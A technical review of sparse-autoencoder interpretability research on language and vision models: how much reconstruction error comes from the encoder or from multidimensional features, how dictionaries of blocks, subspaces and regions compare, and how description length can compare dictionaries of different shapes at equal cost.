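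### How much is the encoder's fault?

The encoder may also choose the wrong atoms or scores. Classical sparse coding searches for good scores separately for every activation. An SAE's encoder computes them in one pass, which is faster but less precise, according to *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's result and the best possible one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that this gap can remain even when the dictionary allows a better sparse reconstruction.

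To measure the encoder's contribution to the error, Engels, Smith and Tegmark used inference-time optimization. They kept each SAE's atoms but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that picks atoms one by one to reduce the remaining error, using as many active atoms for each activation as the original SAE. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the share of the error they attribute to the encoder is very small. They suspect that the search mainly corrects easy linear errors, such as reconstructed vectors that are too short.

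This makes a weak encoder an unlikely explanation for most of the nonlinear error, but the error could still come from the SAE. Gradient pursuit is greedy, so it may miss the best combination of atoms, and it can only use atoms that were trained alongside the original encoder. In the circle example, a perfect search with one active atom would give the same result as the encoder, which already picks the nearest atom.

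The paper interprets nonlinear error as coming mostly from the SAE. It models the error as the sum of three terms: features not yet learned, a dense component of the activation that fits in no low-dimensional subspace, and error that the SAE introduces when it reconstructs features it has learned. To test how these terms relate to linear and nonlinear error, the paper treats an SAE's reconstructions as activations and passes them through the SAE again. Noise added to the input, standing in for the dense component, correlated at 0.98 with the linear error that remained after allowing for missing features, and at 0.14 with the nonlinear error. Noise added to the output, standing in for introduced error, correlated at 0.90 with the nonlinear error.

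The experiment is a useful calibration for noise, but it did not include a known manifold. A circle lies in a plane, so it does not belong to the dense component under the paper's definition. When an SAE tiles a circle coarsely, the resulting error would count as introduced by the SAE, so error in that category can still come from a multidimensional feature.

### Does the nonlinear error contain features?

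Engels, Smith and Tegmark trained one new SAE on the linear part of the 16,000-atom SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. A language model's descriptions of the new atoms were also about five percentage points less accurate for the nonlinear part. They take these results as a sign that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. The differences are in the expected direction but small, and both parts were hard to reconstruct.

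They also measured how each kind of error affects the language model's predictions. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raises the model's loss. Adding back either the linear or the nonlinear error reversed part of that increase, roughly in proportion to the error's size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more. Removing the nonlinear error therefore makes the model's predictions worse. But adding it back would also lower the loss if it only cancelled mistakes made by the SAE, so the result does not show that it contains features the model uses.

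Some of the nonlinear error can be traced to earlier parts of the network. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Linear regressions on the SAE reconstructions of these components explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The layer 20 reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular, because the error is defined by subtracting that reconstruction from the activation.

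### Dense atoms and other explanations

Later work supports the view that activations contain dense structure, but does not show that this structure is multidimensional. Many SAEs have dense atoms, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were artefacts of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace spanned by the dense atoms from the activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense atoms. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary atoms, dense atoms still appeared.

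Most of the densest atoms come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Each pair covers the two halves of one line, so it describes a one-dimensional feature that is almost always present. Some pairs track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how certain the model is about the next token. Sun and colleagues also found pairs whose meaning seemed to depend on the text. These distinguished healthcare from a press conference in one passage and two unrelated topics in another.

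These atoms are part of the reconstruction, not the error, but they suggest what some of the error could be. An SAE limited to a few dozen active atoms may not be able to represent every signal that is present on most tokens. One-dimensional signals that it left out would add to the error, or "dark matter", without being curved or multidimensional. However, a line that tracks position could be the most visible part of a curve, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character counts.

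SAEs can also fail even if every feature is a single direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) attributes failures to correlations between features when the number of active features per input is set incorrectly, and argues that nonlinear features are not needed to explain these failures. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that features can be recovered too weakly or be missing from the dictionary when they are not sparse enough for the encoder to separate.

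### Do newer SAEs leave less nonlinear error?

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) repeated the split of SAE error into linearly predictable and nonlinear parts, using SAEs trained only on medical text at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's, and their errors were less linearly predictable, but their nonlinear error was higher. The abstract describes the remaining error as "smaller" and more purely nonlinear. "Smaller" can be true of the total error but not of the nonlinear part, since both are measured against the variance of the activations. Narrower training data seem to have reduced the error from missing features but not the rest. The comparison also gives little evidence about SAE design, because both sets of SAEs use JumpReLU.

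Other recent methods target the part of an activation that a linear map can predict. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable component before training the SAE. Its SAEs explained less variance than standard ones, but the language model performed better when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once. A lower total error would not show how much of the error is multidimensional structure, because the reduction could come entirely from the linearly predictable part.

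The split between linear and nonlinear error therefore puts no useful bounds on how much of the error is multidimensional structure. Circles that the SAE misses count as linear error, circles that it tiles with several atoms count as nonlinear error, and one-dimensional features can produce both. A more direct test would examine the error for one continuous concept, such as colour or age. If an SAE is tiling that concept's manifold, the error should be smallest at values where an atom points and largest midway between neighbouring atoms. Error from dense noise or unrelated missing features should not follow this pattern.

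## Do dictionaries of subspaces or regions reconstruct activations better?

Another way to test whether single directions are too restrictive is to train a dictionary with larger units, such as blocks of several directions, and see whether it fits better. The result depends largely on what researchers hold equal. On one vision model, blocks explained more variance than single directions when both could use the same number of active units. On GPT-2, blocks reconstructed activations slightly worse when both could use the same number of coordinates.

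### Group SAEs

The smallest change to an SAE leaves its encoder and decoder alone and alters only the sparsity penalty. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann tried this soon after the weekday circle was published, as *Negative Results on Group SAEs* recounts. They divided the atoms into blocks of equal size and penalized the length of each block's list of scores:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(‖h₁‖ + ‖h₂‖ + … + ‖h_G‖)

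Here h_g is the list of scores in block g, and G is the number of blocks. Two atoms with scores of 3 and 4 add 7 to the penalty if they belong to different blocks but only 5 if they share one. Atoms that are often active together should therefore end up in the same block.

They first tested this on artificial activations made from 1,600 ellipses in 200 dimensions, with about 16 present at a time. Ordinary SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 atoms found the right planes but recovered only about half of the variance, and the larger SAE put about twice as many atoms in each plane. In a group SAE with blocks of two, both atoms of a block lay in the same plane, as intended, but they were copies of each other. Copies lower the penalty because one atom with score a adds a to it, while two copies with score a/2 each produce the same vector and add a/√2, which is 29% less. An extra penalty on positive dot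 products within a block made the two atoms perpendicular.

The group SAEs also learned several blocks for each plane, a problem the three researchers never solved. Their design probably made it unavoidable. An SAE's scores cannot be negative, so two perpendicular atoms reach only a quarter of their plane, and covering a full circle with one block active at a time takes four such blocks.

On layer 7 of GPT-2, the group SAE explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE at the same sparsity. The post gives no figures and notes that ReLU SAEs already performed well below the best SAEs available. Versions of the group SAE with TopK, or with a separate gate that controls which atoms are active, showed no gain, and TopK worked especially badly.

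The small gain did not come from giving each circle its own block. For the months of the year, Engels compared the 25 most relevant atoms of each SAE. Many of the group SAE's atoms responded to several neighbouring months, while the ordinary SAE's atoms mostly responded to one. About half of the group SAE's 25 atoms shared a block with another of the 25, but both SAEs needed many atoms to cover the plane.

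Fixed blocks also make training harder. The penalty falls once related atoms share a block, but before that, nothing pushes them into the same block. When Engels shuffled the atoms of an SAE trained on synthetic data and resumed training, the SAE did not recover the correct blocks.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive a block dictionary from the additive mixture of manifolds, the model in which an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds. They assume that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of b dimensions. Each block is off with some fixed probability, and when it is on, its coordinates can fall anywhere in a ball with equal probability. If the activation also contains Gaussian noise, the most probable set of coordinates minimizes

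½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

An active block costs λ wherever its coordinates lie in the ball. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers. Each computes a list z_g of b scores for every block and adds up the contributions of the active blocks:

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

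The rows of D_g are the b directions of block g. Two of the featurizers select blocks with a block TopK, which keeps the k blocks with the largest lengths ‖z_g‖ and sets the others to zero. The third uses a block soft-threshold:

z_g → max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0) z_g

This shortens each block's vector of scores by θ without changing its direction, and removes blocks whose vector is shorter than θ. With θ = 1, the scores (3, 4), which have length 5, become (2.4, 3.2), which have length 4.

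The three featurizers combine these rules with different encoders and losses:

- The Vanilla version has a free linear encoder followed by block TopK, and its loss is the squared error.
- The Grassmannian version also uses block TopK and the squared error, but the directions within a block must be perpendicular and of unit length. Its encoder is the decoder transposed and multiplied by a single learned scale, which roughly halves the number of parameters.
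- The Group Lasso version has a free linear encoder followed by the soft-threshold, with a learned θ for each block. Its loss adds the same sum of block lengths as the group SAE's.

All three also have an auxiliary loss that trains the next k blocks in the ranking to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed.

None of them applies a ReLU to the scores. A ReLU would restrict each block to a cone, as in the group SAEs, whereas the model uses the whole subspace. It would also make the result depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating a block's directions and scores together leaves its contribution unchanged, but can make a positive score negative, and a ReLU would then set it to zero. Both selection rules use only the Euclidean norm of the scores because rotation doesn't change it.

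### Why larger blocks win the sweep

Fel and colleagues trained their featurizers on final-layer image-patch activations from DINOv3, a vision model whose activations have 768 entries. They varied the block size from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768 and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64. Excluding the largest combinations left 96 configurations of each featurizer, or 288 in all. Blocks of size 1 served as the directional SAE, a well-controlled baseline because it shares its training procedure and signed scores with the larger blocks. However, it differs from a standard SAE, in which each atom covers only a ray.

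For all three featurizers, R² on held-out activations rose with the number of blocks, the number of active blocks and the block size. The advantage over single directions shrank as the dictionaries widened.

This ordering is nearly guaranteed. Any dictionary of single directions can be turned into one with blocks of two by giving each direction an arbitrary partner whose score is always zero. The reconstructions stay the same, so the best dictionary with blocks of two fits at least as well as the best dictionary of single directions. Similarly, adding blocks or allowing more of them to be active cannot worsen the best fit, because the extra blocks can go unused or have scores of zero. A trained featurizer can fall short of the best possible one, so the sweep confirms that training works reasonably well, but it does not show that DINOv3's features are multidimensional.

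The comparison used equal numbers of blocks and active blocks, but not equal numbers of atoms or coordinates. With 64 active units, single directions describe a patch with 64 numbers, while blocks of six use 384, which is half the number of entries in the activation. Even a random fixed subspace would capture 50% of the variance on average if it had 384 dimensions, but only 8% if it had 64.

The large gains in narrow dictionaries have a similar explanation. Replacing single directions with blocks of four raises the number of atoms in the narrowest dictionaries from 4,096 to 16,384. Extra atoms improve reconstruction most when a dictionary has few, whether or not they come in blocks. Fel and colleagues suggest that a wide dictionary can already cover a feature with several small blocks.

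The guarantee reverses when both dictionaries have the same number of atoms and use the same number of coordinates per activation. For example, one dictionary might have 8,192 blocks of four atoms, with 16 blocks active, and the other 32,768 single atoms, with 64 active. Any choice of 16 blocks is also a choice of 64 atoms, so with signed scores and ideal training, the single directions fit at least as well.

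The ranking of the two methods is therefore not very informative in either comparison, but the size of the gap at an equal number of coordinates is. If blocks reconstruct activations almost as well as freely chosen atoms, the atoms probably tend to be active in fixed groups. If blocks do much worse, they force the dictionary to activate unneeded directions. Fel and colleagues instead rank the featurizers by description length.

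### Subspace-Aware SAEs on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi compared blocks with single directions on GPT-2 at equal coordinates. Their Subspace-Aware SAE has a linear encoder with signed scores and keeps the k blocks with the largest lengths, much like the Vanilla featurizer. It differs mainly in its loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖D₁E₁‖_* + ‖D₂E₂‖_* + … + ‖D_G E_G‖_*)

E_g and D_g are the encoder and decoder matrices of block g, so D_gE_g maps an activation to that block's contribution. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the map's singular values, which measure how much it stretches its input along each main axis. The penalty shrinks axes that contribute little, so a block with room for six dimensions can represent a feature that needs only two. It also discourages duplicate blocks, because a plane covered by two blocks is penalized twice. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature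 spread evenly over a sphere, with one active block and a small enough penalty, every optimal solution uses the same block for almost every input.

On synthetic activations, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still more than the one dimension these features need. Explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%.

In the main comparison, every method was trained on 300 million tokens of layer 7 activations from GPT-2, with 24,576 atoms and 120 active coordinates. The Subspace-Aware SAE's active coordinates came in 20 blocks of six. Reconstruction was measured with a cross-entropy (CE) score, which shows how well GPT-2 predicts the next word when reconstructions replace the activations, on a scale from 0% (activations set to zero) to 100% (original activations). The Subspace-Aware SAE scored 98.7%, a TopK SAE 99.6%,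 and a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the active count only on average over a batch, 99.7%.

A second set of runs, with 12,288 atoms, varied the block size. The table gives the CE scores:

| | 30 active coordinates | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE (single atoms) | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Blocks of 2 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Blocks of 4 | – | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
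| Blocks of 6 | 95.8% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Blocks of 8 | – | – | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Larger blocks never score higher within a column of the table, but they do when the number of active blocks is equal. With 30 active blocks, the score is 98.2% for blocks of two, 98.8% for blocks of four and 99.3% for blocks of eight.

However, 30 single atoms scored 98.7%, more than 30 blocks of two, even though the blocks had twice as many coordinates. The larger unit therefore cannot be the whole explanation. One likely reason is that 12,288 atoms make only 6,144 blocks of two, which leaves fewer units to choose from. The nuclear-norm penalty may also have reduced accuracy. In addition, the comparison was not fully matched, because Dalili and Mahdavi normalized inputs for the Subspace-Aware SAEs but not for the single-atom SAEs, and normalization changes how much each token counts towards the loss.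 A Subspace-Aware SAE with blocks of size 1 would have separated these effects from the effect of block structure.

They also compared their method with published ReLU SAEs, with less held equal:

| Model | Method | Atoms | Training tokens | Active coordinates | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ReLU SAE | 24,576 | 300 million | 60 | 99.1% |
| GPT-2 | Subspace-Aware SAE | 12,288 | 150 million | 60 | 98.8% |
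| Mistral 7B | ReLU SAE | 65,536 | 1 billion | 285 | 96.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Subspace-Aware SAE | 32,768 | 500 million | 80 | 98.6% |

On Mistral, blocks left less than half as much variance unexplained as the SAE did, while using far fewer coordinates. But the SAE used an older design with a penalty on the scores, and the comparison included no TopK SAE trained on the same data, so changing the sparsity rule alone might account for much of the difference.

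The GPT-2 figures are close, but the gap could be larger than it looks. Delisle and Tan found about 97% of the variance along one direction in a middle layer of GPT-2. If that also holds here, and both methods reconstruct that direction perfectly, the two methods leave about 29% and 39% of the remaining variance unexplained.

Blocks did better on the synthetic activations that combine features of 1 to 16 dimensions. With 64 active coordinates and no nuclear-norm penalty, four blocks of sixteen coordinates each explained 95.6% of the variance of sixteen-dimensional features, compared with 92.6% for a TopK SAE. The TopK SAE did better on one-dimensional features, explaining 99.5% of the variance compared with 97.8% for the blocks.

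With 32 active coordinates, the result depended on how well the block size matched the features' dimension. Blocks of eight explained 97.6% of the variance of eight-dimensional features, compared with 96.7% for the TopK SAE, but only 84.1% for twelve-dimensional features, compared with 94.3%. A twelve-dimensional feature needs two blocks of eight, but the dictionary could activate only four blocks for the four features in each activation, so using two for one feature left too few for the others. On sixteen-dimensional features, the blocks explained 83.0% and the TopK SAE only 47.1%.

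In theory, freely chosen atoms cannot reconstruct activations worse than blocks with the same number of coordinates, but they sometimes did. The small dictionary is a likely reason, since the TopK SAE seems to use two opposed atoms for each axis, while blocks with signed scores need only one.

### Regions instead of subspaces

The methods so far describe an activation as a sum of contributions from several blocks. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space of activations into regions and describes each activation by the region it falls in and its position there. It uses a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s.

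Each region j has a centre μ_j and a matrix W_j whose columns are its main directions of variation. The model assumes that an activation arises in two steps. One region is drawn at random, and a point is then drawn near its centre:

x = μ_j + W_j z + noise

The coordinates z follow a standard normal distribution, so each region is a flattened Gaussian cloud. Training adjusts the centres, directions, noise level and relative sizes of the regions to maximize the probability of the observed activations, whereas SAEs minimize squared error. A region that assigns a high probability to an activation may still leave part of it to the noise term.

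To describe a new activation, the fitted model computes the probability p_j that it came from each region, and the most likely coordinates z_j within that region. The reconstruction is a weighted average:

x̂ = p₁(μ₁ + W₁z₁) + p₂(μ₂ + W₂z₂) + …

The weights add up to 1, and one region often receives nearly all the weight. Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such models on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations for each model. The models have roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. The largest store about 350,000 vectors, but when one region has nearly all the weight, they describe an activation with a region label and ten coordinates.

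Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. A concept often extended over several regions. A language model judged that, of 670 regions sampled from the models with 8,000 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours and 20% with all three. For example, neighbouring regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger group for emotions. Flat regions can therefore tile a curved concept much as atoms tile a circle, though each region covers a patch with several dimensions.

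Shafran and colleagues compared their regions with published SAEs on interpretability, locating the variables a model uses, and steering its output. These comparisons don't establish which method has the lower reconstruction error. They do show that regions reconstruct an activation from far fewer terms, typically a centre and one offset instead of dozens of atoms, though a reconstruction from few terms can still be inaccurate.

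### A mixture is not a sum

The difference between choosing one region and adding several subspaces is clearest with two features. Suppose both features are present, and each is a circle of radius 1, in planes perpendicular to each other. The activation is a + b, where a is a point on the first circle and b is a point on the second. Its squared length is 2.

A dictionary with one block for each plane uses both blocks and reconstructs the activation exactly, with four coordinates. A mixture with one region for each plane can use only one plane at a time. If it uses the first, it reconstructs a but misses b, which accounts for half of the activation's squared length.

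Dividing the weight between the regions helps less than one might expect. With a weight of p on the first plane and 1 − p on the second, the reconstruction is pa + (1 − p)b, and the squared error is

(1 − p)² + p²

This is smallest when p = 1/2, where it is 1/2, so the squared error is still a quarter of the activation's squared length. The reconstruction then points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be. The weights express uncertainty about which region produced the activation, so a weight of 1/2 on each region does not mean that both features are fully present.

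When an activation is the sum of n perpendicular features of equal size, the best weighted average of those features leaves a share (1 − 1/n)² of its squared length unexplained. With four features, it reconstructs only 44%. When Fel and colleagues fitted an MFA to synthetic activations that each combined four of 128 features, R² levelled off at a similar value, about 0.47.

A mixture can avoid this problem by having a region for each combination. In the two-circle example, a single region with four directions that span both planes would reconstruct every activation exactly. But 100 circles that occur two at a time have 4,950 possible pairs, so a mixture would need 4,950 regions, while a sum would need 100 blocks. The synthetic activations with four of 128 features have about 10.7 million possible combinations. Real features do not occur in every combination, so a mixture for an actual language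 model would need fewer regions than these counts.

Choosing one region works well if activations fall into separate clusters. In a language model's embedding layer, each token has one fixed vector, so a dictionary with one atom per token reconstructs every activation perfectly with a single active atom. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* uses this example to question whether dictionary learning is the right tool, because the days of the week form a rough circle even in this layer. The dictionary would reconstruct each day's vector without describing that circle.

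An activation can also be reconstructed as a sum of vectors from several of the subspaces that a mixture learns. Fel and colleagues took the subspaces from their fitted MFA, selected the few that best fitted each activation, and chose all their coordinates together to minimize the squared error. This recovered the individual features far better, but it drops the assumption, used to train the mixture, that each activation comes from a single component.

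Dalili and Mahdavi sorted 120,000 activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 256 clusters and found the 16 directions of greatest variance in each. They then reconstructed each new activation from up to 16 of the resulting 16-dimensional subspaces. This captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for PCA with 256 components. Both methods used at most 256 coordinates per activation, but the cluster method could choose its directions from 4,096. A comparison with an SAE, which also selects from a large set of directions, would be more informative.

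These percentages also can't be compared with the 98.8% that the Subspace-Aware SAE reached on the same layer with 60 coordinates. The activations must have been selected or scaled differently, because if one direction had held 97% of the variance in this test, PCA would have captured at least that much.

### Other curved units

In 2026, Francel proposed SMixAE, a sparse mixture of autoencoders, for finding manifolds in language models. Fel and colleagues describe its encoder as a set of small networks, or experts, that each compress the activation to a few numbers. Although SMixAE is called a mixture, it adds up the contributions of the experts with the largest outputs.

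SMixAE's encoder contains a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without removing them. On the synthetic activations, SMixAE recovered individual features better than the MFA but less well than the block-sparse featurizers. Replacing the leaky ReLU with signed scores and using block TopK for each activation closed about half the gap. This experiment did not measure how well SMixAE reconstructs a language model's activations.

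Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis proposed in 2025, change how a unit reads the activation. A bilinear unit multiplies two linear readings, so its score is a quadratic function of the activation. Two units can work together to detect a circle. If u and w are perpendicular unit vectors that span the circle's plane, and each unit squares one reading, their scores add up to

(u · x)² + (w · x)²

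which is the squared distance from the origin within that plane. It has the same value all the way around the circle, so the pair can detect that the weekday feature is present whatever the day. No single linear reading can do this. The sum does not specify which day it is, however, so reconstructing the activation takes further information.

In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose a model for data that lie on a union of manifolds, and prove that its best solutions recover certain data of this kind. In a union, each point lies on one of the manifolds, so the proof does not automatically cover sums of points from several manifolds. They report that on images and language-model activations, their model needs fewer active numbers than SAEs of equal capacity, without a higher reconstruction error. This could be evidence for manifolds over single directions, but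 it does not show whether the gain comes from the shape of the features or from a better encoder.

### What the comparisons held equal

The table lists the reconstruction results that bear most directly on blocks and regions. "Coordinates" means active coordinates.

| Method | Model | Metric | Held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group SAE, blocks of 2 | GPT-2 | Explained variance | Sparsity | Slightly above a ReLU SAE; no gain for gated or TopK versions |
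| Subspace-Aware SAE, blocks of 6 | GPT-2 | CE score | Atoms, coordinates, training tokens | 98.7%, against 99.6% for TopK |
| Subspace-Aware SAE, blocks of 6 | GPT-2 | Explained variance | Coordinates | 98.8%, against 99.1% for a ReLU SAE with twice as many atoms |
| Subspace-Aware SAE, blocks of 8 | Mistral 7B | Explained variance | None of atoms, coordinates or tokens | 98.6%, against 96.7% for a ReLU SAE |
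| Block-sparse featurizers | DINOv3 | R² | Number of blocks, active blocks | Rises with block size |
| Sums of cluster subspaces | GPT-2 | Explained variance | Maximum coordinates | 84.0%, against 74.5% for PCA |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Synthetic sums of four features | R² | Training data | Levels off at about 0.47; no overall R² given for the TopK SAE |
| Union-of-manifolds model | Language-model activations | Sparsity and error | Capacity | Fewer active numbers than an SAE, without higher error |

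None of these papers reports a language-model version of the control that Fel and colleagues used on DINOv3, which varied only the block size in training. The GPT-2 experiments come closest, but they lack blocks of size 1 with normalized inputs. For mixtures of factor analyzers, the main missing result is a comparison of their squared error on Llama or Gemma activations with that of an SAE with the same number of active coordinates. Testing SMixAE and bilinear autoencoders on those activations would also help, because the synthetic data are sums of manifolds, which favours methods that assume such sums.

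The DINOv3 results may not hold for text. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks applied directly to language or video would fit poorly, because the structure of those activations can also depend on time and hierarchy.

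## How can dictionaries of different shapes be compared at equal cost?

An active block of four directions contributes four numbers and needs one label to identify it, while four separate atoms contribute the same number of values but need four labels. A fair comparison has to account for both the numbers and the labels.

### What to hold equal

Suppose a dictionary has 8,192 blocks of four directions and uses 16 of them for each activation. There are at least four ways to choose a single-direction dictionary to compare it with:

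| Held equal | Single-direction dictionary | Which side the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | 16 active atoms | Blocks, which use 64 numbers against 16 |
| Active coordinates | 64 active atoms | Atoms, because any 64 can be active together |
| Stored vectors | 32,768 atoms | Neither, until one also fixes the active count |
| Bits | Any size and active count with the same total | Depends on the code |

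*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares both kinds of dictionary on models that control robots, and states which budget each comparison matches. One comparison roughly matches stored vectors and coordinates, with 21 active blocks of three against 63 active atoms. Another counts each block or atom as one unit. The researchers looked for the smallest set of features they could edit to redirect a robot's predicted reach from one object to another. At the token that names the object, they needed 2.15 blocks on average, or 3.50 atoms. The edits used fewer blocks than atoms but nearly twice as many coordinates, about 6.5 against 3.50, because each block has three.

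Matching parameters also requires accounting for whether a dictionary has a separate encoder. In tests on synthetic data, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, match parameters and active coordinates. The Grassmannian version they study encodes and decodes with the same directions, so an SAE with a separate encoder would have only half as many atoms for the same number of parameters.

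*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses a simpler rule that counts only the active atoms and ignores the size of the dictionary. Taken literally, this rule favors ever larger dictionaries, up to one with a separate atom for every activation, which needs only one active atom each time but explains nothing. Counting bits avoids this because identifying an atom takes more bits as the dictionary grows.

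### From active atoms to bits

The minimum description length principle prefers the explanation that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits for the explanation itself. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for every activation, the labels and scores of the active atoms. With k active atoms out of M and B bits per score, each activation costs at most

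k(B + log₂ M)

A published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 atoms, of which about 65 are active. Identifying the active atoms and sending their scores at 7 bits each takes 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, although its formula gives about 2,006. With either figure, the SAE takes fewer bits than both extremes.

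The SAE's advantage over the plain activation is smaller than it looks. The SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance, and Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that the comparison is therefore slightly unfair. An ideal code for the plain activation that may also lose 7% needs at most 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,470 bits. The SAE's figure is also too high, because the formula includes bits for the order of the active atoms, which carries no information. Without the order, choosing 65 atoms out of 25,000 takes 647 bits instead of 950, and the total falls to about 1,100.

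A sparsity penalty can also favour a dictionary with a longer description length. Suppose two features each occur in 10% of activations, independently of each other. With one atom for each feature, 0.20 atoms are active on average, and transmitting which ones are active takes 0.938 bits. Adding a third atom that replaces the other two when both features occur lowers the average to 0.19 but raises the number of bits to 0.954.

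Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs of different widths with the same reconstruction error. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its atoms looked like pen strokes. Wider and sparser SAEs had atoms that resembled whole digits, and narrower ones had atoms that resembled small fragments. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset and relies on a human judgement that strokes are the right parts.

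They pointed out that a dictionary of subspaces could take fewer bits to transmit, because directions that are active together can share a label, but they did not compare subspaces with single directions.

### The four terms

Fel and colleagues used description length to choose a block size. They also transmit the residual r, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, so that every dictionary reaches the same accuracy. For a dictionary of G blocks with k active, the number of bits per activation is

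L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G, so the first term, called the support term, is the cost of the labels. The other terms are the costs of the coordinates z, the residual, and the dictionary D, whose cost is spread over N tokens.

The coordinate and residual terms use a standard result from information theory. Transmitting a Gaussian number of variance σ² with an average squared error of δ takes ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, or none if σ² is below δ. Quadrupling the variance therefore adds one bit.

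For the coordinates, Fel and colleagues take the activations on which block g is active and compute the covariance matrix of its scores. The eigenvalues σ²_gj of this matrix are the variances along the block's principal axes. If p_g is the share of tokens on which the block is active,

L(z) = Σ_g p_g Σ_j ½ log₂(σ²_gj/δ)

The residual gets the same treatment on held-out activations. Its covariance matrix has d eigenvalues λ_a, one for each dimension of the activation:

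L(r) = Σ_a ½ log₂(λ_a/δ)

Both sums leave out any variance below δ. For the dictionary, specifying a b-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes b(d − b) parameters, and each parameter costs ½ log₂ N bits:

L(D)/N = ½ G b(d − b) log₂ N ÷ N

Storing 8,192 blocks of four 768-dimensional vectors takes about 250 bits per token if the dataset has one million tokens, but only about 3 if it has 100 million. With enough data, the stored vectors therefore add almost nothing to the bits per token.

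The allowed error δ is 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of a reference variance that is the same for every dictionary. The main results use 20%, an error that some vision tasks tolerate.

### How much a block saves on labels

Choosing 16 four-dimensional blocks out of 8,192 takes log₂ C(8192, 16), or about 164 bits. Choosing 64 single atoms out of 32,768, with the same number of stored vectors and active coordinates, takes about 664 bits. The extra 500 bits come to nearly 8 per active coordinate. That may well be more than it takes to encode the coordinate's value, since a coordinate whose variance is 16 times the allowed mean squared error needs only 2 bits.

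However, this saving assumes that the SAE needs as many atoms as the blocks have coordinates. At 5 bits per number, the 16 blocks take 484 bits: 164 to identify the blocks and 320 for their coordinates. An SAE with 29 active atoms out of 32,768 takes 477 bits, so the blocks save nothing if those 29 atoms reconstruct the activation equally well.

When points lie on a circle, one active atom can replace two coordinates. The Gaussian formula gives log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, for a two-dimensional block to transmit a point on the circle with 5% error. Eight atoms spaced around the circle reach the same error with one active at a time, and picking one of eight takes 3 bits. The active atom's score barely varies, so transmitting it adds almost no bits. The atoms need fewer bits here because the Gaussian formula treats the block's coordinates as if they could fall anywhere in the plane. A code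 designed for points on a circle would only have to transmit the angle.

The support term also treats every combination of units as equally likely. Suppose an SAE's atoms always fire in fixed groups of four. Its 64 active atoms can then form no more patterns than 16 active blocks can, so a code based on those groups would also need only 164 bits. The support term for the SAE is 500 bits larger because it also counts combinations that never occur. Real atoms fall between fixed groups and complete independence, so blocks actually save between 0 and 500 bits.

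Blocks also fire at unequal rates. An unreviewed model card, *bsf_070926* (2026), describes a dictionary of 4,096 blocks trained on the language model Qwen3-8B, with 16 active per token. Only 362 ever fire, and about eight are always on. The uniform formula gives 148 bits for the labels, but identifying the other eight active blocks among the remaining 354 takes at most about 52 bits.

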